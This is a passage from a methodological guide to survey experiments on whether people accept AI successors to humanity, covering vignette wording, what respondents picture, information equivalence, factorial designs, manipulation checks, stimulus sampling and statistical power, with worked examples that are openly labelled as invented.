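The sentence about goals belongs in every version, because the scenario makes no sense unless the AIs are autonomous, and respondents would otherwise guess how autonomous they are. The next sentence describes ability through familiar work, so the AIs seem competent enough to carry on a civilisation without being called superintelligent. The sentence about agreements and fairness tells respondents about the AIs' character, which they would otherwise have to guess from the AIs' ability. This description favours the AIs, so the results will apply only to well-behaved successors.

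No wording about sentience is neutral. If the text leaves sentience out, respondents will infer some amount of feeling from the rest of the text, and the researcher won't know how much. It is better to assign the two bracketed sentences at random and report both results, although some people won't believe that a machine can feel, regardless of the wording. The first sentence mentions pleasure as well as pain because an AI that can merely "feel" might be miserable, and a respondent could reject it for that reason alone. A researcher who can run only one version should include the choice in the headline result, for example "31 per cent would accept AI successors that can feel".

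## What respondents imagine when the successor is not described

If a survey says only that "advanced AI now exists in their place", respondents will base their picture of the successor on films, the news and the apps on their phones. A survey designer might still choose this wording because it doesn't favour robots over programs and it leaves out faces, labels and sentences about feelings, which can all change people's answers.

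Leaving the successor's form open can be reasonable. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) asked Americans when they expected "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" to arrive, and left both terms undefined because they wanted people's responses to the words themselves. Politicians and newspapers rarely describe AI either, so asking about an undescribed successor is a good way to find out how people would react to a headline about one. But it doesn't reliably show whether they would accept bodiless programs, because the researcher doesn't know how many respondents had those in mind.

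### From the Terminator to ChatGPT

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about the stories that dominate public talk of AI. According to the scholars, the positive stories are too optimistic or treat AI as a kind of magic. In the negative ones, AI outgrows humanity and takes over, or threatens people's jobs and safety. The scholars saw a lack of stories about everyday uses such as cleaning, gardening and caring for the elderly, and they thought the dominant stories mislead the public. Chubb and colleagues point out that they studied experts' beliefs about these stories rather than the stories themselves. They also didn't ask members of the public what they picture.

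ChatGPT came out two years after the interviews and gave millions of people an everyday AI of the kind the scholars had missed. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans for "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives the results for 5,119 adults:

| First thing that comes to mind | Share |
|---|---|
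| Chatbots | 29% |
| Robots and science fiction | 8% |
| Images and videos | 7% |
| Generative AI and large language models | 6% |
| Internet and technology generally | 4% |
| Negative views of AI | 4% |
| Search engines | 3% |

Many more respondents imagined a chatbot than a robot, but no image came close to a majority. The categories in the table add up to 61 per cent, so about four in ten respondents gave a rarer answer or none.

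The second category would also be too broad for a survey about successors. It covers answers that mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The Terminator is a metal skeleton in human skin, whereas HAL, the computer in *2001*, has no body apart from the spaceship it runs. A researcher studying embodiment would have to put them in separate categories.

In August 2023, YouGov gave 1,000 Americans a list of ten technologies and asked which came to mind first when they thought of AI. Robotic automation systems came top with 20 per cent, ahead of text-generation tools (13 per cent) and customer support chatbots (10 per cent). People aged 45 and over were most likely to choose robotics, while younger adults were more likely to think of text tools. The shift from robots to chatbots by 2026 therefore looks large, but a list can suggest answers that people wouldn't have thought of themselves.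 When YouGov asked the same people to answer in their own words, chatbots were already among the most common answers, along with robots and virtual assistants. The phrase "robotic automation systems" also suggests factory machinery more than the robots of science fiction.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, found that Americans became more likely to compare AI to a robot between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and collected 11,790 usable metaphors. The most common comparisons were with a tool such as a calculator (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent) and a search engine (9 per cent), while robots made up 8 per cent. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants also became more common, and those with computers and search engines became rarer. A metaphor isn't quite a mental picture, since someone who compares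 AI to a brain needn't imagine one. Still, the rise in robot comparisons is evidence against the simple view that people stopped thinking of robots once they had used chatbots.

Less common metaphors for AI included a genie and a child (4 per cent each), a god (1 per cent) and a thief (0.5 per cent). Someone who thinks of AI as a god will probably react differently to reading that it has inherited the Earth than someone who thinks of it as a hammer.

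These studies all concern AI in general, and respondents may picture an AI successor differently. Those who normally think of ChatGPT, which waits for instructions, may instead picture an AI from a film when they read the vignette. We found no study that tested this.

Respondents who picture a successor from a film may not be thinking of a frightening one. In the survey by Pauketat and colleagues, people who agreed that "reality matches science fiction" saw slightly more risk in AI, but they also trusted it more and felt more positive about it. Agreement was more strongly linked to trust and positive feelings than to perceived risk. Science fiction fans were also more supportive of protecting sentient AIs. These are only correlations, but they are a reason not to assume that everyone who draws on a film has *The Terminator* in mind.

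### One average from several questions

For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the polling outfit Second Raven asked 500 American adults in October 2025 whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20 per cent disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT, and others of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools. Some had thought of something abstract or futuristic, unlike anything they currently used.

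But the larger divide was between people who had considered only AI's effects on individuals and people who had also considered its effects on society. Among those who had considered only individuals, 62 per cent said that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks and 10 per cent disagreed. Among those who had also considered society, who made up 36 per cent of the sample, 31 per cent agreed and 39 per cent disagreed.

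The overall result is an average of the groups, weighted by their size:

$$\bar{Y} = \sum_k p_k \bar{Y}_k$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of respondents who understood the question in way *k*, and *Ȳ*ₖ is their average answer. With Second Raven's figures, this gives 0.64 × 62 + 0.36 × 31 ≈ 51 per cent, which matches the headline result after rounding. If the share of people who considered society rose to 60 per cent, agreement would fall to about 43 per cent, even if agreement within each group stayed the same. A survey that asked about "AI successors" every few years could show a similar drop after a successful film about murderous robots, even if nobody had changed their mind about any particular kind of successor.

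Second Raven claims that what respondents were thinking about entirely determined their answers. Its data can't show this, because people weren't randomly assigned to think about society. Someone who already dislikes AI has a reason to mention lost jobs when an interviewer asks for an explanation. The study also appeared in the pollster's own newsletter, where it serves as an argument for the pollster's interviewing method.

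The finding still suggests that asking people which machine they pictured isn't enough. Two respondents may both imagine humanoid robots in the year 2500, but one may think about the robots' lives and the other about the people who are gone.

### "Robots/AIs" in the AIMS survey

The AIMS survey deals with this problem by defining its main term, "robots/AIs", as intelligent entities built by humans, "with or without a physical body", that may exist now or in the future. This definition rules out very little, so respondents can keep almost any image they start with. Pauketat and colleagues explain that robots are a type of AI and that they used the double term for clarity, but the label isn't quite neutral because respondents repeatedly see the word "robots".

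*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* summarises the main waves, which also asked how much moral concern people felt for 11 types of AI. Americans showed extra concern for human-like and animal-like AIs, which is indirect evidence about what the general term "robots/AIs" evokes. If everyone who read that term had pictured a robot with a human face, the general questions should have received about the same answers as the questions about human-like AIs. So most people probably pictured something less human, or nothing in particular. But seeing several types together may have widened the gap, and we can't tell from the answers whether most people had the same vague image or half pictured an android and half pictured ordinary software.

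A 2023 supplement with 1,099 respondents focused on large language models. It also asked separately about trust in language models, chatbots, robots and game-playing AI, and people trusted them to different degrees. So answers to a question about trust in "AI" depend partly on which of these respondents have in mind.

Respondents to the supplement also rated how much language models have each of 14 capacities, such as being rational, seeking power and having feelings. Pauketat and colleagues used factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together, and found three clusters. "Being friendly with humans" was grouped with "being rational" and "thinking analytically", while "having feelings" was grouped with "experiencing emotions". People evidently don't take friendliness in a chatbot as a sign of feeling. A respondent who imagines successors as descendants of ChatGPT may therefore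 picture a friendly and rational civilisation without feelings.

Comparing the main waves with the supplement cannot isolate the effect of describing the AI, because the surveys differ in too many ways. Some questions in the main waves specified that the AIs were sentient, and the supplement asked the same questions without that word. But the supplement also put risk and safety first, while the main waves had a clear moral theme.

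In one item in the supplement, respondents chose which universe is better, and one option was a universe without humans. This came close to a judgment about extinction, but the item didn't specify what else that universe would contain. One person may have imagined forests, another bare rock, and a third, after dozens of questions about AI, a civilisation of machines. A respondent who preferred the universe without humans could therefore be a pro-extinctionist or an enthusiast for AI successors.

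*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports on the 2024 wave, in which 17 per cent of a representative American sample believed that sentient robots or AIs already exist, 45 per cent did not and 38 per cent were unsure. Only 29 per cent recalled having had a conversation with a robot or AI, and 48 per cent reported none of the listed experiences with them. A vignette that does not describe the successor therefore leaves some respondents to draw on their own conversations with AI and others to draw only on what they have heard about it. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further wave and another supplement in 2025, but searches up to October 2026 found no results from either.

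### Bill and the deterministic universe

Experimental philosophers, who survey people about philosophical questions, have found that abstract and concrete versions of a question can get opposite answers. The best-known example is in Nichols and Knobe's *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007). Respondents read about Universe A, where everything that happens, including every human decision, is completely caused by what happened before it. One group answered the abstract question of whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 per cent said no. The other group read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary, and 72 per cent said that he was fully morally responsible.

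The two majorities contradict each other, because if nobody in Universe A can be responsible, then neither can Bill. Nichols and Knobe suspected that the murder provokes an emotional reaction that pushes people towards blame. In a further experiment set in a similar universe, 64 per cent held a rapist fully responsible, but only 23 per cent held a tax cheat fully responsible. However, Feltz and Cova (2014) concluded in their meta-analysis *Moral Responsibility and Free Will* that emotional reactions have little effect on such judgments. Emotion may therefore explain only a small part of the difference between answers to the abstract and concrete questions.

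Nahmias and Murray (2010), in *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will*, proposed that many respondents misunderstand the abstract case, thinking that people's wishes and decisions in Universe A make no difference to what they do. The text describes these wishes and decisions only as having causes. Respondents who denied responsibility did tend to agree with statements that decisions make no difference. But Rose and Nichols (2013), in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, reanalysed the question with statistical models of cause and effect and argued that people first judge that nobody in such a universe is responsible, and that this judgment then leads them to say that decisions make no difference.

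This research gives some reason to expect that replacement judgments will shift when the successor is described concretely, but it doesn't predict the direction. Bill's story makes the case concrete by adding a horrible crime, whereas a vignette about successors might add a gentle robot or a menacing one.

The shift may also be smaller than in Bill's case. "Advanced AI now exists in their place" leaves the successor vague, but it is still part of a story about a particular future with a date and an ending. A question about a general principle, such as "Could it ever be acceptable for AI to replace humanity?", would be closer to the question about Universe A. A person might reject the principle and then accept a particular case in which the humans died peacefully and the successors are happy. Researchers who compare a one-line poll question with a long vignette should expect this kind of discrepancy.

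Which part of the story is described concretely also matters. A vignette that introduces a robot called Ada who tends a garden, but refers to the dead only as "humanity", favors the successors. A vignette about the last woman on Earth and her unfinished letters would favor the humans.

### Asking people what they pictured

The simplest way to find out what an abstract description evoked is to ask respondents straight after they give their judgment:

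> When you read about the AI systems that took humanity's place, what, if anything, did you picture? Please describe it in a few words. If you didn't picture anything, just say so.

Asking this question before the judgment would make everyone invent an image, including people who would otherwise have judged the words without one. The phrase "if anything" also helps avoid this, because it lets respondents say they pictured nothing. A researcher with a large enough sample can ask a random tenth of respondents the question first to see whether forming an image changes the ratings.

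The researcher should start with a pilot of perhaps 15 to 20 interviews in which people read the vignette, think aloud and retell it in their own words. This can reveal misunderstandings that typed answers would not. For example, some people may think that the successors are humans with implants, or may not notice that all the humans are dead. The interviewer should be a human, because an AI interviewer like Second Raven's would give participants a vivid example of an AI.

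The pilot answers can then serve as the basis for categories like these:

| Imagined form | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Human-like robots | "Androids you couldn't tell from people" |
| Machine-like robots | "Metal things with arms and wheels" |
| Many programs without bodies | "Lots of ChatGPTs running everything" |
| One central computer | "Something like HAL, in charge of the planet" |
| Altered or uploaded humans | "Us, but inside computers" |
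| No definite form | "I didn't really see anything" |

Whether the imagined successors were friendly or hostile needs a separate code from their form. Pew Research Center listed negative views as a category alongside chatbots and robots, which is fine for a poll about first associations. But in a study of successors, "scary robots" describes both a form and an attitude, and the coder shouldn't have to choose between them. A third code can record whether the respondent was thinking mainly about the successors or about the lost humans.

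Two people should code the answers independently, without seeing the ratings. They will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers usually report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

*p*ₒ is how often the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85 per cent of the answers and chance would produce 40 per cent, kappa is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, which most researchers would consider good enough. Lower values usually mean the categories need clearer definitions.

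With thousands of answers, software can do the first round of sorting. Cheng and colleagues had a program group similar metaphors into 50 clusters, which they merged by hand into 20. About a tenth of the metaphors fitted none of them. The researchers also stopped respondents from pasting text into the answer box and excluded 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's own. These precautions are even more important in a survey about AI successors, where researchers could otherwise mistake a chatbot's description of successors for what respondents imagine.

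The researcher can now compare the ratings of people who imagined different forms, but this comparison is easy to misread. Suppose a study randomly assigns some respondents to read about humanoid robots, some to read about software and some to read only about "advanced AI". For simplicity, suppose also that everyone in the third group imagined either humanoid robots or software. These are invented averages on a 7-point scale of acceptance:

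| Successor | Average when the text specified this form | Average among "advanced AI" readers who imagined it | Share of "advanced AI" readers who imagined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 3.3 | 2.3 | 25% |
| Software | 2.9 | 3.3 | 75% |

Among readers of the abstract version, those who imagined robots were a full point less accepting of replacement. The robot body itself does not explain their lower ratings, because specifying a robot raised acceptance by 0.4 points when readers were randomly assigned to versions. Both results can be true if people who already fear AI are more likely to imagine robots when the text leaves the form open, and their fear also lowers their ratings. Age could have a similar effect, since older Americans were more likely to associate AI with robotics in YouGov's poll.

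Respondents may also form their image of the successor after making their judgment, as Rose and Nichols argued about beliefs in Universe A. A respondent who has just called replacement completely unacceptable may describe a more sinister machine than the one she had in mind, because it fits her answer better.

The overall average doesn't reveal this distortion. Weighting the averages of the randomly assigned groups by the imagined shares predicts 0.25 × 3.3 + 0.75 × 2.9 = 3.0 for the abstract version, close to its actual average of 0.25 × 2.3 + 0.75 × 3.3 = 3.05. A researcher can remove some of the distortion by measuring age and fear of AI at the start of the survey and adjusting for them. But there will always be other reasons why one person imagines an android and another a data centre, and adjustment can't remove the influence of unmeasured ones.

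## Building a fair comparison between depictions

Randomly assigning respondents to read about robots or software prevents their fears from influencing which successor they have in mind. But they may still infer more from the vignette than the researcher intended. Someone who reads about a humanoid robot learns that the successors have bodies, and may also assume that they are conscious, friendly, and only a few thousand in number. If people who read about the robot find replacement more acceptable, the body may have affected their judgment only by prompting these assumptions.

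Two versions of a vignette have *information equivalence* if they differ only in the intended feature, in what respondents infer as well as in what they read. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give a formal definition, which for robots and software amounts to

$$B_i(\text{humanoid}) = B_i(\text{software}) \quad \text{for every respondent } i$$

Here *B*ᵢ is everything respondent *i* believes about the successors and their history, apart from their form. Nobody can read both versions for the first time, so a researcher can't check the condition for any one person. But if it holds, the two groups should have the same beliefs on average, which the researcher can check by asking them.

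Some studies don't need information equivalence. A newspaper editor who wants to know how a photograph of a robot affects readers should count the effects of whatever study participants infer from it, because readers will make the same inferences. Researchers need equivalence when they want to know whether people care about the robot's body itself. According to Dafoe and colleagues, only 14 per cent of the scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed showed any awareness of the problem such inferences can cause.

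### What people infer from one fact

In the main experiment by Dafoe and colleagues, run in July 2015, 3,080 Americans read about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months, and said whether they would support using military force against it. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers also asked respondents about ten background features, such as the country's region, religion, wealth and trade with the United States. They asked what these had been like ten years earlier, so that respondents would be less likely to treat them as results of democracy.

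In the basic version, the two groups gave different answers about all ten features. People who read "democracy" were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly white and Christian country allied with the United States. Dafoe and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which respondents know roughly which features go together in the real world and adjust their beliefs accordingly.

Respondents who read about AI successors will probably make similar inferences. They will tend to attribute more capacity for experience to a humanoid than to software, as the earlier studies of faces suggest. They may also imagine fewer humanoids than programs, because programs are easy to copy. If they know films in which robots carry guns, they may imagine a more violent takeover by humanoids.

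Asking people not to make such inferences probably won't help. Dafoe and colleagues told some respondents that the situation was general and not about any country in the news, but they made much the same inferences as the other respondents.

In this experiment, the inferences didn't change the main conclusion. In every version, including the one that best controlled their background beliefs, people were less willing to attack a democracy. But researchers can't know beforehand whether such inferences will change a study's conclusion.

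### Stating, measuring or varying the other facts

A researcher can state the facts that respondents would otherwise guess. In another version of the war vignette, Dafoe and colleagues described the country's alliances, trade and military strength. The two groups' beliefs about alliances, trade and closely related topics, such as joint military exercises, became more similar. But their beliefs about religion, race, wealth and region still differed widely. A vignette about AI successors would therefore need separate statements about whether they can feel, how they behave, how many there are and how humans died out.

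The more facts a vignette specifies, the harder it is to believe. Respondents can accept gentle AIs or AIs that killed everyone, but they will struggle to accept gentle AIs that killed everyone. Long texts also tire people. Stating the same fact in every version can even make readers' assumptions differ more between versions. For example, if every version mentions that the AIs grew out of military projects, readers of the robot version may imagine soldiers, while readers of the software version imagine logistics programs. Their beliefs about violence could then differ more than if the vignette had not mentioned the military.

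Measuring background beliefs shows whether the versions are equivalent. Dafoe and colleagues call this a *placebo test*, because the researcher looks for an effect where there should be none. A good placebo question concerns something that the depiction is likely to suggest, that could affect the replacement judgment, and that the successor's form could not itself have caused. The last condition is awkward for feelings, since some people think that a mind needs a body. If giving an AI a body really would make it conscious, then believing so is not a mistake about the background. The researcher can borrow the trick of asking about the past:

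> Think of the time when people had built these AIs but had not yet decided what form to give them. Could the AIs feel pleasure or pain then?

Placebo questions reveal a problem but don't fix it. Adjusting the acceptance ratings for differences in perceived feeling isn't a reliable fix, because those perceptions weren't randomly assigned and something else, such as anxiety, could affect both the perceptions and the ratings. Asking the placebo questions before or after the judgment may also affect the answers, as it may with questions about what people pictured. Dafoe and colleagues randomised the order and found no relevant effects, but people have probably thought more about nuclear weapons, the topic of that study, than about AI successors, so the result may not apply here. The safest option is to recruit a few hundred extra people who read the vignettes and answer only the placebo questions.

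The researcher can also vary the other fact at random, for instance by saying that the AIs can feel in half of the vignettes and can't in the other half. This shows how much the ability to feel matters and whether the body's effect depends on it. Ladak and colleagues randomly varied 11 features at once in a conjoint experiment. But the body's average effect then depends on the mix of vignettes. If the body matters only for AIs that can feel, its average effect will be twice as large when all the AIs can feel as when half of them can. Each additional fact also requires more respondents.

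### A lottery inside the story

Dafoe and colleagues got the best results by adding a chance event to the story. In this version, the country was a fragile democracy when an officer shot at its president. Either the president survived and the country stayed democratic, or he died and the army took over. Because chance decided the country's type of government, respondents had less reason to infer anything else from it. Most of the differences in background beliefs became much smaller, even for alliances and trade, which the other version had described explicitly.

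For AI successors, the chance event could be a draw:

> By 2290, engineers had built ten billion AIs. They had two plans for housing the AIs, and both cost the same. A public draw with equal odds decided that the AIs would [*live in metal bodies with faces, arms and legs* / *run on computers in data centres, without bodies*].

Both groups read about the same ten billion AIs, so the form is no clue to how the engineers built them or why.

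The words "equal chance" are there because of another experiment, in which Dafoe and colleagues varied whether an employee had won subsidised childcare in a company lottery. Respondents' beliefs about the company still differed somewhat with the result. The researchers suspect that those who read about losing imagined a lottery with few places, perhaps held only for publicity, while those who read about winning imagined a generous one.

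A draw also limits what the result can show. Respondents may see a body that engineers add at the end as superficial, and react more strongly to robots that have always had bodies. Some will find it absurd to choose a civilisation's form by lot. The method can't include an abstract description like "advanced AI", because a draw must have a specific result.

### An experiment with twelve versions

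A more conventional design, called a *factorial design*, combines every depiction with every version of the other facts. This vignette has three parts that vary:

> It is the year 2500, and no humans remain. [*Ending.*] Long ago, people agreed that AI systems should carry on after them. About ten billion of these AIs now exist. [*Form.*] They set their own goals, keep their agreements and treat each other fairly. [*Feeling.*] They do the work that human scientists, artists and officials used to do.

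| Part | Wordings |
|---|---|
| Form | "They have metal bodies with faces, arms and legs." / "They have no bodies and run on computers in data centres." / "They are a very advanced form of AI." |
| Feeling | "They can feel, and they feel pleasure far more often than pain." / no sentence |
| Ending | "Over two centuries people freely chose to have fewer children, and the last of them died of old age." / "A war between human states killed everyone within a month. No AI took part in it." |

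A computer randomly assigns each respondent one of 12 versions (3 × 2 × 2). The robots are visibly mechanical because androids that pass for human evoke much more threat. A researcher interested in that threat could add androids as a fourth form.

The violent ending has humans killing each other, because AIs that killed humans would conflict with the sentence about fairness. A researcher who wanted to study conquest by AI would have to remove that sentence from all twelve versions, and respondents would then guess the AIs' character from their form.

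Comparing the peaceful and violent endings shows whether the successor's form affects judgments more after one than after the other. But if most respondents give ratings near the bottom of the scale after the war, whatever form the successor takes, this floor effect could hide a difference. Because every respondent reads how the humans died, the design also can't show how much of a depiction effect comes from robots making people imagine violence. Measuring that would require a third group that reads nothing about the ending.

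### How much of the effect passes through inference

The sentence about feeling is present in some versions and absent from others for exactly this purpose. Here are some invented averages on a 7-point scale of acceptance, for the peaceful ending:

| Form | Feeling not mentioned | "They can feel" |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Software without a body | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| "Very advanced form of AI" | 3.0 | 3.5 |

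If the vignette doesn't mention feeling, people accept the robots more than the software by 0.5 points. This is the *total effect* of the depiction, which includes anything people infer about feeling. If all the AIs can feel, the difference shrinks to 0.2, which methodologists call the *controlled direct effect*. The part that disappears is the *eliminated effect*:

$$E = (3.4 - 2.9) - (3.7 - 3.5) = 0.3$$

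The obvious interpretation, which depends on some assumptions, is that 0.3 of the 0.5 points arose because people assumed that robots feel more than software does. Separating out this effect is probably the best use of the design.

This kind of analysis requires that the sentence about feeling affect acceptance only by changing what people believe about feeling. But the sentence might also make them suspect that the survey is about machine welfare, and so give feeling more weight than they would have given their own guess about it. Dafoe and colleagues call such analysis promising for features such as race, which can't plausibly be assigned at random, but warn that it needs assumptions much like information equivalence.

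The eliminated effect can also arise without any inference from the body. Suppose nobody thinks that either kind of AI can feel until they read that it can, and that reading this raises acceptance by 0.3 points for robots and 0.6 for software, perhaps because software seemed emptier to begin with. The subtraction again gives 0.3. Statisticians call this kind of difference an *interaction*. Acceptance ratings alone can't separate it from inference, but the extra people who answered only the background questions can help. If they credit robots and software with the same amount of feeling when the vignette doesn't mention it, inference is not the explanation.

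Believing that AIs can feel may not make people more accepting of AI successors. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports that 59 per cent of Americans surveyed agreed that AIs with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AIs without it, while 14 per cent disagreed. In experiments on sentience and autonomy by Pauketat and colleagues, this fear mostly disappeared once the text specified how autonomous the AI was, so every version here specifies this. If some of the fear remains, the estimated effect of sentience will combine it with people's concern for AIs that can feel.

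The design can also reveal two reactions that cancel each other out, as concern and threat did in the earlier example of a metal humanoid. If both the humanoid and the software can feel, the humanoid no longer evokes more concern than the software but still seems more threatening, and its acceptance falls 0.24 points below the software's.

### Respondents who don't believe that machines can feel

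All of this is simplest if people believe the sentence "They can feel", and many won't. Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. By subjective experience they meant having a point of view of one's own, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure or pain. Respondents then gave the probability that no AI would ever have it:

| | Median | Mean | A quarter of respondents answered at least |
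|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 10% | 29% | 50% |
| US public | 25% | 37% | 70% |

The typical American thinks that AI will probably have experiences one day, but a quarter put the chance that it never will at 70 per cent or more. Researchers and the public were both more doubtful about the AI of 2024, giving median chances of 1 per cent and 5 per cent respectively that it already had experiences. Setting the vignette in 2500 should make the premise easier to accept, but it won't convince people who think no machine could ever feel.

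Other evidence suggests that doubt is even more common. In PRISM's podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, the psychologist Lucius Caviola says that only about 23 per cent of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible in principle. This is hard to reconcile with the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, which Caviola helped to run. People may find it easier to express doubt by answering "no" than by choosing a percentage.

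Telling people that an AI is conscious does little to persuade them. In the experiment with Emma, the AI who seemed entirely human, one group also had to assume that all experts agreed she had real feelings. According to PRISM, this raised their ratings of her feelings, but the average remained well below the rating for an ant. That average combines very different views, since many participants gave Emma high ratings and many others gave her extremely low ones.

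Later groups in that experiment read that Emma was also a close friend and an exact digital copy of a human brain, and then that she had a lifelike body as well. The body raised the ratings again, from slightly below the ant's to about the same level. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, which reports this experiment and four smaller ones (3,455 participants in total), lists a physical body among the factors that increased belief in an AI's consciousness. Participants who read about the embodied Emma also met her in person rather than online, which may account for part of the increase. Still, people seem to use the body as a clue to feeling even after reading that the AI can feel.

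This matters for the invented results above. Suppose the extra respondents who answered only background questions believed that the successors could feel in these proportions:

| Form | Feeling not mentioned | "They can feel" |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 40% | 60% |
| Software without a body | 10% | 50% |

The sentence convinced another 40 per cent of readers that the software had feelings, and acceptance of software rose by 0.6 points. For robots, the figures were 20 per cent and 0.3 points. In both cases, acceptance rose by 0.15 points for every 10 per cent of readers convinced. Even with the sentence, the share of readers who believed in the robots' feelings was 10 percentage points higher than for software, which accounts for 0.15 of the remaining 0.2-point gap. The body itself would then account for only 0.05 points. Readers' inferences about feelings would explain 0.45 of the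 original 0.5-point gap, rather than the 0.3 estimated before accounting for readers who disbelieved the sentence.

The same figures can be used to estimate how believing the sentence changes someone's judgment. Statisticians divide the change in acceptance by the change in the share who believe, which for software gives 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 points. This is the average effect on the people the sentence convinced. It may not apply to people who would believe in software's feelings anyway or whom no sentence could persuade. The estimate is valid only if the sentence affects acceptance solely through belief and makes nobody more sceptical.

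People who read the sentence without believing it are like patients in a drug trial who don't take their pills. Statisticians call this noncompliance. *Accounting for Noncompliance in Survey Experiments* (Harden, Sokhey and Runge, 2018) proposes ways to measure it and lists the effects that researchers can still estimate.

Before respondents see the vignette, a researcher can also ask them whether a machine could ever feel, ideally in a separate survey a week earlier so that the question isn't fresh in their minds. The vignette can't have influenced these answers, so the researcher can safely report the depiction effect separately for believers, who think a machine could feel, and sceptics, who don't. If a robot body raises acceptance only among believers, that would be good evidence for the concern route. If it raises acceptance equally in both groups, favouritism towards human-looking things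 is a better explanation.

### Checks, and why failing one shouldn't remove anybody

A *manipulation check* tests whether respondents understood and believed what the vignette was meant to convey. Understanding and belief need separate questions, because someone who answers "no" to "Can these AIs feel?" may have missed the sentence saying that they can, or may have read it and not believed it.

Comprehension questions should refer explicitly to the story. The expert questionnaire *Forecasting digital minds takeoff scenarios Jan 2025* (2025), for example, defined "digital mind" and then required respondents to tick the systems that fitted the definition. An AI that could do nearly all economically useful work didn't count, while one with subjective experience and a human-like capacity for welfare did. Experts could pass without thinking that such a system would ever exist. Researchers surveying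 people about successors could similarly ask, "In this story, which of these statements are true?", and then, "Setting the story aside, do you think AIs like these could really feel anything?"

Excluding everyone who fails a check can leave groups that are no longer comparable, because the depiction may affect who passes. Many researchers exclude these people on the grounds that they didn't receive the intended information.

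Suppose 400 people read about robots that can feel and 400 about software that can feel. Half of each group are enthusiasts about AI, who rate replacement at 4.5, and half are sceptics, who rate it at 2.5. In this example, the successor's form makes no difference to anybody, so both groups average 3.5. The researcher then keeps only the people who believe that the AIs can feel:

| Version | Enthusiasts kept | Sceptics kept | Average before exclusion | Average after exclusion |
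|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 180 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Software | 160 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

Software now seems almost half a point more acceptable than robots, even though nobody changed their mind. Sceptics found it much harder to believe that software could have feelings than that robots could, so most of those who read about software are no longer in the sample. A larger sample would only make this false result look more certain.

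The main analysis should include everyone who received a version, whatever they answered afterwards. Respondents who fail a comprehension question can reread the vignette and try again, as long as this applies to every version. Researchers can safely exclude careless respondents before they receive a version, for instance with a question that asks them to select a particular answer. Dreksler and colleagues removed 12 of 838 members of the public with an attention check that they had announced in advance, too few to change their results much.

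### One robot or twenty

So far, surveys have used only one description for each form of AI successor. A different robot might have received different ratings, just as ratings of perceived mind changed when Müller and colleagues switched pictures. *Stimulus sampling* addresses this problem by using many pictures or texts for each type of depiction.

To see how much this matters, suppose people who see the same picture give ratings with a standard deviation of 1, so that differences are in the same units as *d*. Suppose also that pictures of the same type differ in how favourably people react to them, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each type has *k* pictures and *n* people, and each person sees one picture.

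The average for one type is uncertain because the researcher happened to choose these pictures and to recruit these people. The choice of pictures contributes a variance of 0.2² / *k* = 0.04 / *k*, and the people contribute 1 / *n*. A comparison involves two types, so both amounts double. The standard error, which measures how far the observed difference typically falls from the true one, is the square root of the total:

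$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2(0.04)}{k} + \frac{2}{n}}$$

With 400 people and one picture per type, this is √(0.08 + 0.005) ≈ 0.29. With twenty pictures per type, it is √(0.004 + 0.005) ≈ 0.095, about a third as large.

| Pictures per type | SE with 400 people per type | SE with 4,000 people per type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.095 | 0.067 |
| 40 | 0.084 | 0.050 |

If a survey uses only one picture of each type, recruiting ten times as many people hardly improves the result, because they all react to the same two pictures. Adding nineteen more pictures of each type helps far more and costs very little.

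Most standard tests leave out the variation that comes from the choice of pictures. With one picture and 400 people per type, the standard error in such a test would be 0.07 instead of 0.29. Even if robots and software were equally acceptable on average, about 63 per cent of studies would show a "significant" difference, instead of the intended 5 per cent. With twenty pictures per type, the same test would still show such a difference in about 14 per cent of studies. The analysis also has to account for the choice of pictures. A simple way is to average the ratings for each picture and then compare the twenty robot averages with the twenty software averages.

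The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and a pilot study can provide a better estimate. The researcher also needs a rule for choosing the pictures, such as taking the first twenty full-body images that meet written criteria, to avoid picking favourites.

Software has no obvious visual form, and a photograph of a data centre makes it seem physical and rather bleak. To compare robots with software, it is easier to write twenty short scenes, such as AIs repairing a telescope or holding an election, each in a robot version and a software version. The appeal of each scene then affects both versions about equally and largely cancels out.

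### How many people to ask

A study's *power* is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. Ignoring differences between pictures, the number of people needed in each of two groups is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

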